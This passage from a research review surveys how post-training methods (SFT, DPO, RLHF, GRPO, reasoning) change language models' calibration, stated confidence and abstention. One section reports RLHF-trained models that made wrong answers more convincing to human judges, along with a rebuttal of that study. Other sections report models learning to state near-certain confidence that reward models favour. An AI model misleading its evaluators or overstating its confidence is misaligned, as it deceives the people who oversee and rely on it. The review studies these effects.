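Zhu and colleagues used token probabilities to measure calibration on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage (a test of factual memory), and answering MMLU questions. To study pretraining, they tested eight Pythia models with 70M to 12B parameters. On ordinary text, all eight had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. On the factual task, larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. On MMLU, every model's accuracy was close to chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident.

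Longer pretraining had a similar effect. In the 1.4B model, ECE on MMLU kept falling while accuracy barely changed, but ECE rose at the last checkpoint. Calibration can therefore improve without any gain in accuracy if a model that can't answer the questions becomes less confident in its guesses.

The instruction-tuning experiments started from the original Llama 7B and compared training on Alpaca, most of which an OpenAI model wrote starting from 175 human-written tasks, with training on OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Each run used the same amount of data, lasted three epochs, and either updated all the weights or used LoRA. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, but calibration generally got worse, and it declined further with each epoch. Updating all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration most on all three tasks, while OpenAssistant did less harm. With LoRA, ECE often rose by only about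 0.001 as training went on.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to diversity, because Alpaca's replies cluster more tightly by meaning than OpenAssistant's, though they say this explanation is mostly intuition. Another possible reason is that a model wrote Alpaca's replies. Text sampled from a model tends to be more predictable than text written by people, and training on it can raise confidence, as with the synthetic data in the last section. The datasets differ in both diversity and source, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

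For RLHF, they trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of replies from three language models, then used it to train the Alpaca-tuned model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. ECE didn't rise significantly, even after three epochs.

### When SFT harms calibration

Instruction tuning minimizes log loss, as pretraining does, so there is no obvious reason it should harm calibration. In the Mistral family that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, the SFT model stayed well calibrated but the DPO model didn't. Yaldiz and colleagues found that SFT on labelled decisions greatly improved calibration, lowering ECE to about 7 points on CommonsenseQA and 4 on a content-moderation test.

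Log loss rewards calibration only on the distribution a model is trained on. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a task on which it is right 90% of the time, so it learns to answer with 90% confidence. If it keeps that confidence on a harder test, where it is right only half the time, its ECE there is 0.40. Measuring log loss on the training task would not reveal this miscalibration.

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, tested this almost directly. They split the probability of a reply into two parts:

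P(reply) = P(answer | format) × P(format)

A base model given a multiple-choice question may begin with "Let's think step by step" instead of a letter. Five worked examples in the prompt are enough to fix this formatting problem, and the model's confidence in the letters is then well calibrated. Ideally, fine-tuning would also change the format and leave the probabilities of the answers alone.

He et al. fine-tuned a 13B Llama model to judge whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, with answers in the form "(A)". They trained three versions, computing the loss on only the opening bracket, only the letter, or both, and tested each on MMLU. The model trained only on the bracket had about the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model with worked examples in its prompt. The two models trained on the letter were overconfident. All three runs used log loss on the same examples,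 so the overconfidence came from learning to be confident about the answers to a different, simpler task.

General instruction tuning has the same weakness. Its loss covers the whole reply, but general instructions include few questions like those in MMLU, so little in the training keeps the model's probabilities for the answer letters accurate there. Repeating the data makes this worse, because high confidence in a memorized reply is correct only on the training set. This fits a puzzling result from Zhu and colleagues. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, their model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further epochs on the same data quickly reversed the gain. It also fits the experiment on known facts in the last section, where full confidence was correct for every training question.

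Log loss directly penalizes overconfidence when the training questions resemble the test questions and include ones the model gets wrong. The match doesn't have to be exact, since Yaldiz and colleagues' gains from SFT carried over to questions outside the training distribution. This may be because a model that has learned from its mistakes on one set of questions becomes less certain about such decisions in general.

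All three of He and colleagues' models used LoRA, and two still became overconfident. LoRA may reduce the side effects of training on unrelated text, as Zhu and colleagues found, but it doesn't protect calibration when the loss directly trains the answers.

### Preference collapse

Preference training doesn't minimize the log loss of the answers. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the resulting overconfidence to "preference collapse". If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a model that reflected this split would choose A 70% of the time. Under preference collapse, it chooses A more often than that, and in the extreme case always.

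Collapse can happen even when the reward is accurate. RLHF and DPO usually treat the share of people who prefer A as a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards, so a 70% preference means a difference of ln(0.7/0.3). If we put this into the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, we get

policy(A) / policy(B) = reference(A) / reference(B) × (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

If the reference model gives both replies equal probability, the policy keeps the 70:30 split at β = 1, but the odds in favor of A rise to about 4,800 to 1 at β = 0.1.

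Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over from replies, where the preference may be about style, to multiple-choice options. The model puts nearly all of its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right. They tested four open post-trained models on questions mixed from three multiple-choice tests and found ECEs between 0.14 and 0.20. But they didn't check whether the models with more collapsed preferences were also more overconfident, so the connection is still a hypothesis.

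One of the four models, Vicuna-7B, is also a poor example of RLHF. Xiao and colleagues classify it as an RLHF model, but its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Its ECE of 0.142 was the lowest of the four, and preference collapse could have caused that error only indirectly, through the ChatGPT replies it learned from.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by training Qwen3-4B with SFT and with DPO on identical data. For the classification tasks, each DPO pair used the SFT target label as the preferred reply and a randomly chosen wrong label as the rejected reply. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO made calibration worse.

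The paper attributes DPO's result to "reward exploitation", but preference collapse is enough to explain it. In the earlier example of three answers that are right 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, if the rejected label is random, the first answer is preferred in two thirds of its pairs with the second. SFT on these labels would lead to odds of 2 to 1 between them. The paper set β to 0.05, so if the reference model found the two answers equally likely, DPO's optimum would be odds of 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to one. A run of 1,600 steps at a low learning rate presumably stops far short of that optimum, but it moves the odds in that direction.

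### Calibratable and non-calibratable models

Xiao and colleagues also ask when developers can restore calibration without losing accuracy. The answer depends on a threshold, which is the highest accuracy that a given architecture can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below the threshold are in the calibratable regime, where an ECE of zero is possible without losing accuracy, and models above it are in the non-calibratable regime, where an ECE of zero is impossible.

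They also prove two bounds using the target calibration error, which is the average gap, over all the options, between a model's probabilities and the target model's. First, a model's classwise ECE, which averages the calibration error over the options, is never greater than this gap. Second, for any accuracy, there is a model with that accuracy whose gap is at most twice the distance between the accuracy and the threshold. With a threshold of 60%, for example, there is a model with 70% accuracy and a classwise ECE of at most 0.2. Badly trained models with the same accuracy can be far above this bound.

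The non-calibratable regime tells us less than its name suggests. A model above the threshold can't have an ECE of zero because, if it did, it would itself have been the target. So that part is true by definition, and what matters is where the threshold lies. Chidambaram and Ge's classifier reached an ECE close to zero just by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence. If an architecture can represent the same trick for its most accurate model, the threshold is the highest accuracy it can reach, and no model is in the non-calibratable regime. (For classwise ECE, the model would have to give each option the share of cases in which that option is right when the model picks a given letter.)

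Xiao and colleagues leave open where the threshold lies. Their framework therefore doesn't prove that accuracy and calibration must conflict, though a particular fine-tuning method can still improve one while worsening the other. They place most preference-trained models in the calibratable regime. The simpler of their two remedies, covered in a later section, is ordinary SFT on labelled multiple-choice questions.

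### Reward models and stated confidence

Preference collapse concerns token probabilities, but Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied stated confidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* and found a bias in the reward models. They used about 3,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply labelled as better, from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the replies, using a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence. They then compared a reward model's scores for the same reply with high and low confidence.

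Another test paired the worse reply with high confidence and the better reply with low confidence. The table shows how often each model preferred the reply named in the column heading, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Worse reply, no confidence added | High-confidence copy of the better reply | High-confidence copy of the worse reply | Worse reply with high confidence over better reply with low |
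|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8% | 97% | 87% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 17% | 97% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 25% | 60% | 59% | 36% |

Both dedicated reward models preferred high confidence on the better replies, which is reasonable, but also on most of the worse ones. ArmoRM usually picked the better reply when neither had a confidence line, but adding high confidence to the worse reply and low confidence to the better one reversed its choice in more than half of the pairs. Tulu-2-DPO, a language model trained with DPO whose implied reward can be used to score replies, had a much weaker bias. The labels in RewardBench reflect tone and length as well as correctness, so the test doesn't cleanly separate right answers from wrong ones.

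Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, starting from SFT models. They tested each on six sets of questions, with and without chain-of-thought reasoning. They write that PPO raised ECE compared with SFT, but in their results for Llama 3, ECE fell in 9 of the 12 combinations of question set and prompt.

Higher accuracy explains most of these falls in ECE. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence. This sum rose after PPO in all 24 combinations for the two models, by about one percentage point on average. PPO therefore seems to have made the models slightly more confident, but accuracy often rose by more, so ECE fell in 13 of the 24 combinations.

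A control run gives much better evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the language model. In ordinary PPO, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had few scores to favor. In the control run, the researchers used the same reward model but asked for a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning:

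| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.926 | 0.589 |
| | PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.937 | 0.582 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.997 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | SFT | 41.1% | 0.461 | 0.873 | 0.551 |
| | PPO | 46.5% | 0.425 | 0.890 | 0.544 |
| | PPO with confidence requests | 44.1% | 0.548 | 0.988 | 0.525 |

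When the training prompts asked for confidence, Llama 3 learned to state nearly 100% almost every time. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy was the highest of the three, but its AUROC was close to chance. Over all 12 combinations for Llama 3, the sum of accuracy and ECE was 5.6 points higher than after SFT, compared with 1.1 points for ordinary PPO. In Mistral 7B, the control run raised this sum by only 1.5 points, so the size of the effect depends on the model or on its reward model. Leng and colleagues' remedies, which a later section covers, correct either the reward model or its scores.

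### Why RLHF looked harmless in 2023

Leng and colleagues' results make Zhu and colleagues' finding on RLHF less surprising. Ordinary PPO changed Llama 3's stated confidence only a little, and researchers who reported only ECE could easily have concluded that PPO did no harm. In addition, Zhu and colleagues measured token probability, so they wouldn't have seen a change in the numbers a model writes when asked how sure it is.

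Three epochs of training on Alpaca had already damaged the model's calibration before RLHF began, so RLHF had less left to damage. The preference data were GPT-4's rankings of replies by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a weaker open model. People's judgments of closely matched replies might have rewarded confident wording more strongly, although the study can't show this.

The training method may have been just as important. The RLHF runs used LoRA, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning in the same study. Their learning rate was about a twentieth of the rate used for instruction tuning with LoRA. RLHF may have preserved calibration only because it changed the model very little. DPO, which harmed calibration in the comparison on identical data, is also a different algorithm from RLHF.

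He et al. reached a different conclusion with the same base model. They tested versions of Llama 7B from AlpacaFarm, a project for comparing methods of preference training, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU. Confidence rose at every stage of post-training, whether or not accuracy did. It seems safer to read Zhu et al.'s result as showing that one mild form of RLHF did little to worsen the calibration of a model that was already miscalibrated.

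### What readers believe

People judge an answer by its arguments as well as by any stated confidence, and preference training can change the arguments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained a 7B Llama 2 model to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and a 7B coding model to solve programming problems, then trained both with PPO.

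For the passage questions, the researchers used two reward models. One was trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from different models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

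The researchers hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. Correctness barely improved after RLHF, but the judges approved more of the answers.

| Setting | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
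| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. On the passages, the judges were also more often 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities, because the payment scheme discouraged people from answering 50%.

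In the task-specific setting, approval rose by only 6 points while the judges' error rate rose by nearly 16. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would have risen by 10.8 percentage points, and the share that were right and accepted would have fallen by 4.8. So training made the judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making all answers sound better.

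*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) argues that flaws in the training setup caused much of this. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although the average passage had about 5,000, so in most cases the model couldn't have found the answer. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. In the programming task, the training code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

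They repeated the training for one of the three settings, passages with the general reward model. This time they gave the language model and the reward model the full passage, used a language model that could handle longer text, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose substantially along with the reward. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

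Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model, since people with little time can't check a long article either. That fairly describes some human feedback, but their paper mentions neither choice and presents the setup as standard practice. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and its measurements still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. Those measurements show that rewarding arguments nobody can check may produce more convincing errors, but they are weak evidence about RLHF when the model and the reward model can both read the passage.

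## Controlled experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In RLVR with GRPO, each response earns a reward of 1 or 0, and training reinforces it according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses to a question are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, as Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) set out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Confidence doesn't affect the advantage, so a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gets the same −0.58 as one given with 55%. Any change in calibration is therefore a side effect of training for accuracy.

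### Confidence during a GRPO run

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with eight responses per question. During training, they measured its token confidence on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

They also report that PCE, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their text gives these as AIME24 figures, but their results table lists them as averages over five mathematics tests. On AIME24 alone, PCE rose from 0.431 to 0.505 while accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%. These are the five-test averages for two confidence signals:

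| Signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE fell with both signals, but the PCE of token probability rose. A rise in PCE while accuracy improves would normally be strong evidence of worse calibration, but here the reported PCE is larger than ECE. That is impossible under the published formula, because PCE leaves out some of the terms in ECE. Perhaps Ma and colleagues divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number of answers. PCE would then measure how large the overconfidence is where it occurs, but not how common it is.

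The confidence curve doesn't match the table either. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With 98% confidence and 42.5% accuracy on AIME24, ECE would have to be at least 0.555, but the table gives 0.370. The paper defines token confidence as the probability of the whole response, but the curve can't show that, because a response of a thousand tokens, each with probability 0.999, has a total probability of only 0.37. An average per token would explain the curve's values of 0.88 to 0.98. In that case, the curve shows that the model's wording became more predictable, not necessarily that the model became more confident in its answer.

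AUROC avoids these problems of scale because it depends only on the order of the confidences. It fell for both signals and ended close to chance for stated confidence, so GRPO made the model's confidence less useful for finding its mistakes in mathematics. GRPO does not always have this effect, since a run on code in the same paper raised AUROC on each of three programming tests, for example from 0.659 to 0.788 on the second of two versions of LiveCodeBench.

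### SFT and GRPO from the same starting models

Yaldiz and colleagues compared GRPO with SFT, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. They trained each model on 500 CommonsenseQA questions or on 500 prompts from OpenAI Moderation, where the task is to label a prompt as safe or unsafe. They also tested the models on a related dataset not used in training, which was OpenBookQA for CommonsenseQA and XSTest for OpenAI Moderation. They measured confidence as the token probability of the final letter or label. ECE is in percentage points.

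| Test | Model | Accuracy: start | SFT | GRPO | ECE: start | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 1.7B | 67.49% | 68.55% | 73.67% | 29.91 | 7.36 | 24.39 |
| | 4B | 76.97% | 79.12% | 81.84% | 20.96 | 8.81 | 16.98 |
| | 8B | 80.51% | 81.33% | 83.78% | 16.78 | 5.96 | 14.80 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.7B | 78.80% | 79.20% | 86.17% | 18.97 | 4.60 | 11.52 |
| | 4B | 88.40% | 89.80% | 92.79% | 10.67 | 4.76 | 6.74 |
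| | 8B | 91.60% | 91.80% | 94.39% | 7.22 | 4.29 | 4.88 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1.7B | 82.20% | 83.73% | 87.80% | 16.17 | 3.52 | 12.20 |
| | 4B | 74.07% | 87.54% | 88.98% | 24.29 | 5.26 | 11.00 |
| | 8B | 81.78% | 88.08% | 88.81% | 17.33 | 3.91 | 10.68 |
| XSTest | 1.7B | 74.89% | 76.00% | 79.78% | 22.97 | 11.93 | 20.22 |
| | 4B | 80.89% | 86.22% | 87.78% | 18.18 | 8.26 | 12.21 |
| | 8B | 83.56% | 86.78% | 86.22% | 15.45 | 6.84 | 13.54 |

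GRPO was more accurate than SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its accuracy was about 3 points higher on average across all 12. SFT had the lower ECE in every comparison.

GRPO also lowered ECE every time, but it did so by raising accuracy, as in the CommonsenseQA example in the first section. Accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence if a model is overconfident at every level. Across the 12 comparisons, this sum rose from an average of 98.3 to 99.3, so GRPO slightly raised confidence that was already near 100%. By contrast, the 1.7B model's mean confidence on CommonsenseQA was at most 76% after SFT.

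The models differed in more than their training objective, since the SFT models gave only a letter or label, whereas the GRPO models reasoned in writing first. Yaldiz and colleagues expected this reasoning to help GRPO's accuracy, and it could also explain much of the difference in calibration. Running GRPO without reasoning, or SFT on written solutions, would separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training objective.

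### Why the final token is almost always certain

To find out why GRPO didn't improve calibration, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the model gave its final letter or label a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. They conclude that reinforcement learning had no calibrated responses to reinforce.

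They also tested where this certainty comes from by replacing the model's reasoning on each question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer supported by the new reasoning, again with near certainty. The final token thus seems to copy a decision already reached in the reasoning. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, and even wrong reasoning can point to one very clearly.

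The swap test supports this account well, though it is rather easy to pass if the borrowed reasoning states its answer. It also doesn't measure agreement among samples, which can be low even when every final letter has a probability of 99%. Yaldiz and colleagues didn't measure agreement separately, so some of the missing uncertainty may have been in the choice between lines of reasoning.

The lack of calibrated samples also can't be the whole explanation. GRPO would not have favored such samples even if they had been common, because a right answer with a token probability of 0.6 would have earned the same reward as one with 0.99. The shortage matters more when the reward depends on confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, prove that the push toward any stated confidence is then limited by how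 often the model already states it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and training penalizes its Brier score. If it states 60% in one reply out of a hundred and 95% in the rest, the push toward 60% is about 25 times weaker than if it stated each number half the time.

Before training, models rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. Fan and colleagues found the same clustering before training, and GRPO didn't spread the values out. When most answers share a few confidence values, right and wrong answers are often tied, which pulls AUROC toward 0.5. This may help explain the low AUROC of stated confidence in Ma and colleagues' results.

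### The starting models were already post-trained

Ma et al. and Yaldiz et al. both call their starting models "base", but these appear to be the ordinary Qwen3 releases, which have already been post-trained. Ma et al. ran theirs in "non-thinking" mode, one of two modes that Qwen3 gets from post-training. Alibaba releases the pretrained-only versions separately, with "Base" in their names.

So neither study measures what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a model trained only to predict text. Yaldiz and colleagues' models were already about 98% confident, so their confidence could barely rise. The results show that GRPO doesn't correct overconfidence, but not how much it would create in a calibrated model. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text are usually calibrated when they answer directly, so starting from one could give a very different result.

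### When the reward depends on confidence

Reinforcement learning can also produce good calibration. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would strongly affect a cell. The model stated a probability between 1% and 99%, and its reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome.

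The experiments compared four algorithms: PPO, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), and GRPO with and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward from the actual reward, while RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group. Accuracy here is the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
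|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.68 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.68 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy was almost identical, but ordinary GRPO had at least seven times the ECE of the others.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make training favor overconfident forecasts. Suppose an effect occurs 80% of the time, and a group contains one forecast of 80% and one of 90%. The 90% forecast scores 0.12 higher when the effect occurs and 0.69 lower when it doesn't, so the 80% forecast does better by about 0.04 on average. After the division, the higher-scoring forecast in this group always gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores. The 90% forecast scores higher four times out of five, so its average advantage is +0.6 and training favors it.

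Bereket and Leskovec ran a simpler simulation in which the model only had to learn the success rates of 20 categories. With GRPO, the model learned to give the lowest available forecast for categories with success rates below one half and the highest for those above it. With the other three algorithms, its forecasts were close to the true rates, with ECEs of 0.005 or less.

This mechanism can't explain the overconfidence in the experiments of Ma and colleagues or Yaldiz and colleagues, where the reward ignored confidence. But it could affect methods such as RLCR, which add a calibration term to the reward and often use GRPO to optimize it. The other algorithms produced well-calibrated forecasts with the right reward, which counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models overconfident.

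### Abstention

If Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading is right, RLVR should make models abstain less. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise or lacked necessary information, such as mathematics problems that the researchers had cut down to the final question. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing also counted as abstaining. A language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked.

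The most direct evidence on RLVR comes from Tülu 3, a family of open models with a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training. SFT and DPO improved abstention on most kinds of question, although SFT sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues report consistent results for the 70B version. The RLVR stage used PPO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't have caused the drop.

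Their best-known result is that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they came from. One was a Llama 70B model trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, a Qwen2.5 32B model trained on written reasoning. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because it shows the effect of SFT on reasoning text, and only indirectly that of the reinforcement learning behind R1. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but abstention either stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

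The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models. So at least part of the problem is that the models don't act on their uncertainty.

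Abstention and calibration are related but separate, because a model can answer every question and still be calibrated if it states suitably low confidence when it guesses. The drop in recall shows that users got fewer warnings, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't ask for the model's confidence in the answers it gave.

### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts built on the same four 32B models. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and then chose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

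Higher accuracy can't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, four of the six reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but better calibrated:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| OR1-Preview (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5) | 47.0% | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.759 |
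| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.269 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.251 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 Instruct | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.743 |

The sum of accuracy and ECE fell by 7 to 13 points in these pairs, so the reasoning models probably stated lower confidence. Their AUROC also improved, which means their confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

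Yoon and colleagues report identical results for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six tests, which looks like a copying error. None of the three exceptions involves either model, so without the six doubtful comparisons the count would be 27 of 30.

Their other experiments suggest that the benefit comes from how the model reasons before it answers. They edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to remove alternatives and backtracking but keep the steps that supported the final answer. On TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734, while accuracy hardly changed. Removing the part where the model assessed its own confidence made much less difference.

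They then showed ordinary models three examples of this kind of reasoning in the prompt. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Its weights hadn't changed, so at least in GLM-4, reasoning this way improved its confidence estimates without reinforcement learning. Forcing reasoning models to reason longer didn't reliably help.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between instruction-tuned and reasoning models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA, and suggests this is possibly because such questions need little multi-step reasoning. That doesn't explain why Yoon and colleagues found clear gains on TriviaQA, although their prompt also told models to reason about their confidence.

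### Mixed results from deeper reasoning

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence even when they were wrong. They were fairly well calibrated on easier tests such as ARC-Challenge, but much less so on GPQA and on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. In every model, though least strongly in Claude, ECE was higher on tests where accuracy was lower, as expected if stated confidence changes little with difficulty.

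Mei and colleagues then let Claude and o3-mini reason for longer. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because ECE would otherwise have fallen as much as accuracy rose. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose too.

The clearest result comes from the questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the model's mean confidence. More reasoning made both models more confident in their wrong answers, raising mean confidence by 7 points in o3-mini between low and high reasoning and by 2 points in Claude.

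Asking a fresh copy of the model to look for flaws in the original reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude more overconfident. Mei and colleagues didn't compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, so their results don't contradict those of Yoon and colleagues. A reasoning model can be badly overconfident and still be better calibrated than the model it came from.

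### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison model. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason at length with models that don't, so their result includes any benefit of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues compared one model before and after GRPO, in the same non-thinking mode. Both studies used stated confidence, but AUROC improved in most of Yoon and colleagues' comparisons and fell in Ma and colleagues' mathematics results. These findings are compatible if considering alternatives helps a model judge its answer, and training only for correctness doesn't teach it how to report that judgment.

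The choice of confidence measure explains more of the difference. In Yaldiz and colleagues' tests, the final letter came after the reasoning had settled the answer, so its token probability was close to 1. A model can give the token "B" a probability near 1 and then state that B has a 65% chance of being right. The stated number can therefore reflect doubts raised in the reasoning that the token probability does not.

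Results also depend on the task. In Yoon and colleagues' study, the Qwen version of R1-Distill was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart, but on Kirichenko and colleagues' AbstentionBench, the Llama version abstained less than its counterpart. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence level, whereas most AbstentionBench tests measured whether the model expressed doubt without being prompted. A developer checking whether training has damaged a model's sense of its own uncertainty should test it both ways, because a model may report doubt when asked but not otherwise.

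### Larger models

In 2026, Yang and colleagues extended the comparison to larger models, testing Qwen3 at 8B and 32B and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models at 20B and 120B on five sets of questions, with different reasoning settings. Their confidence measures were stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among samples. When they controlled for accuracy, many apparent differences in calibration shrank, and the model that had looked better calibrated often turned out to be the worse calibrated one. Some of the calibration advantage reported for reasoning models on hard problems may therefore only reflect their higher accuracy. This objection is weaker for the factual questions on which Yoon and colleagues' reasoning models were less accurate.

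Yoon and colleagues also found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with model size. But changing a model's reasoning setting or comparing two finished models doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues, Yaldiz and colleagues, and Bereket and Leskovec did train from a fixed starting model, but none of them used a model larger than 8B parameters. The 70B Tülu 3 checkpoints come closest to a test at larger scale, but Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention in those checkpoints, not the calibration of their answers.

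## Controlled experiments on distillation

A distilled student gets much of its confidence from its teacher, and the amount depends on which part of the teacher's output developers train the student to match.

### What the student learns to match

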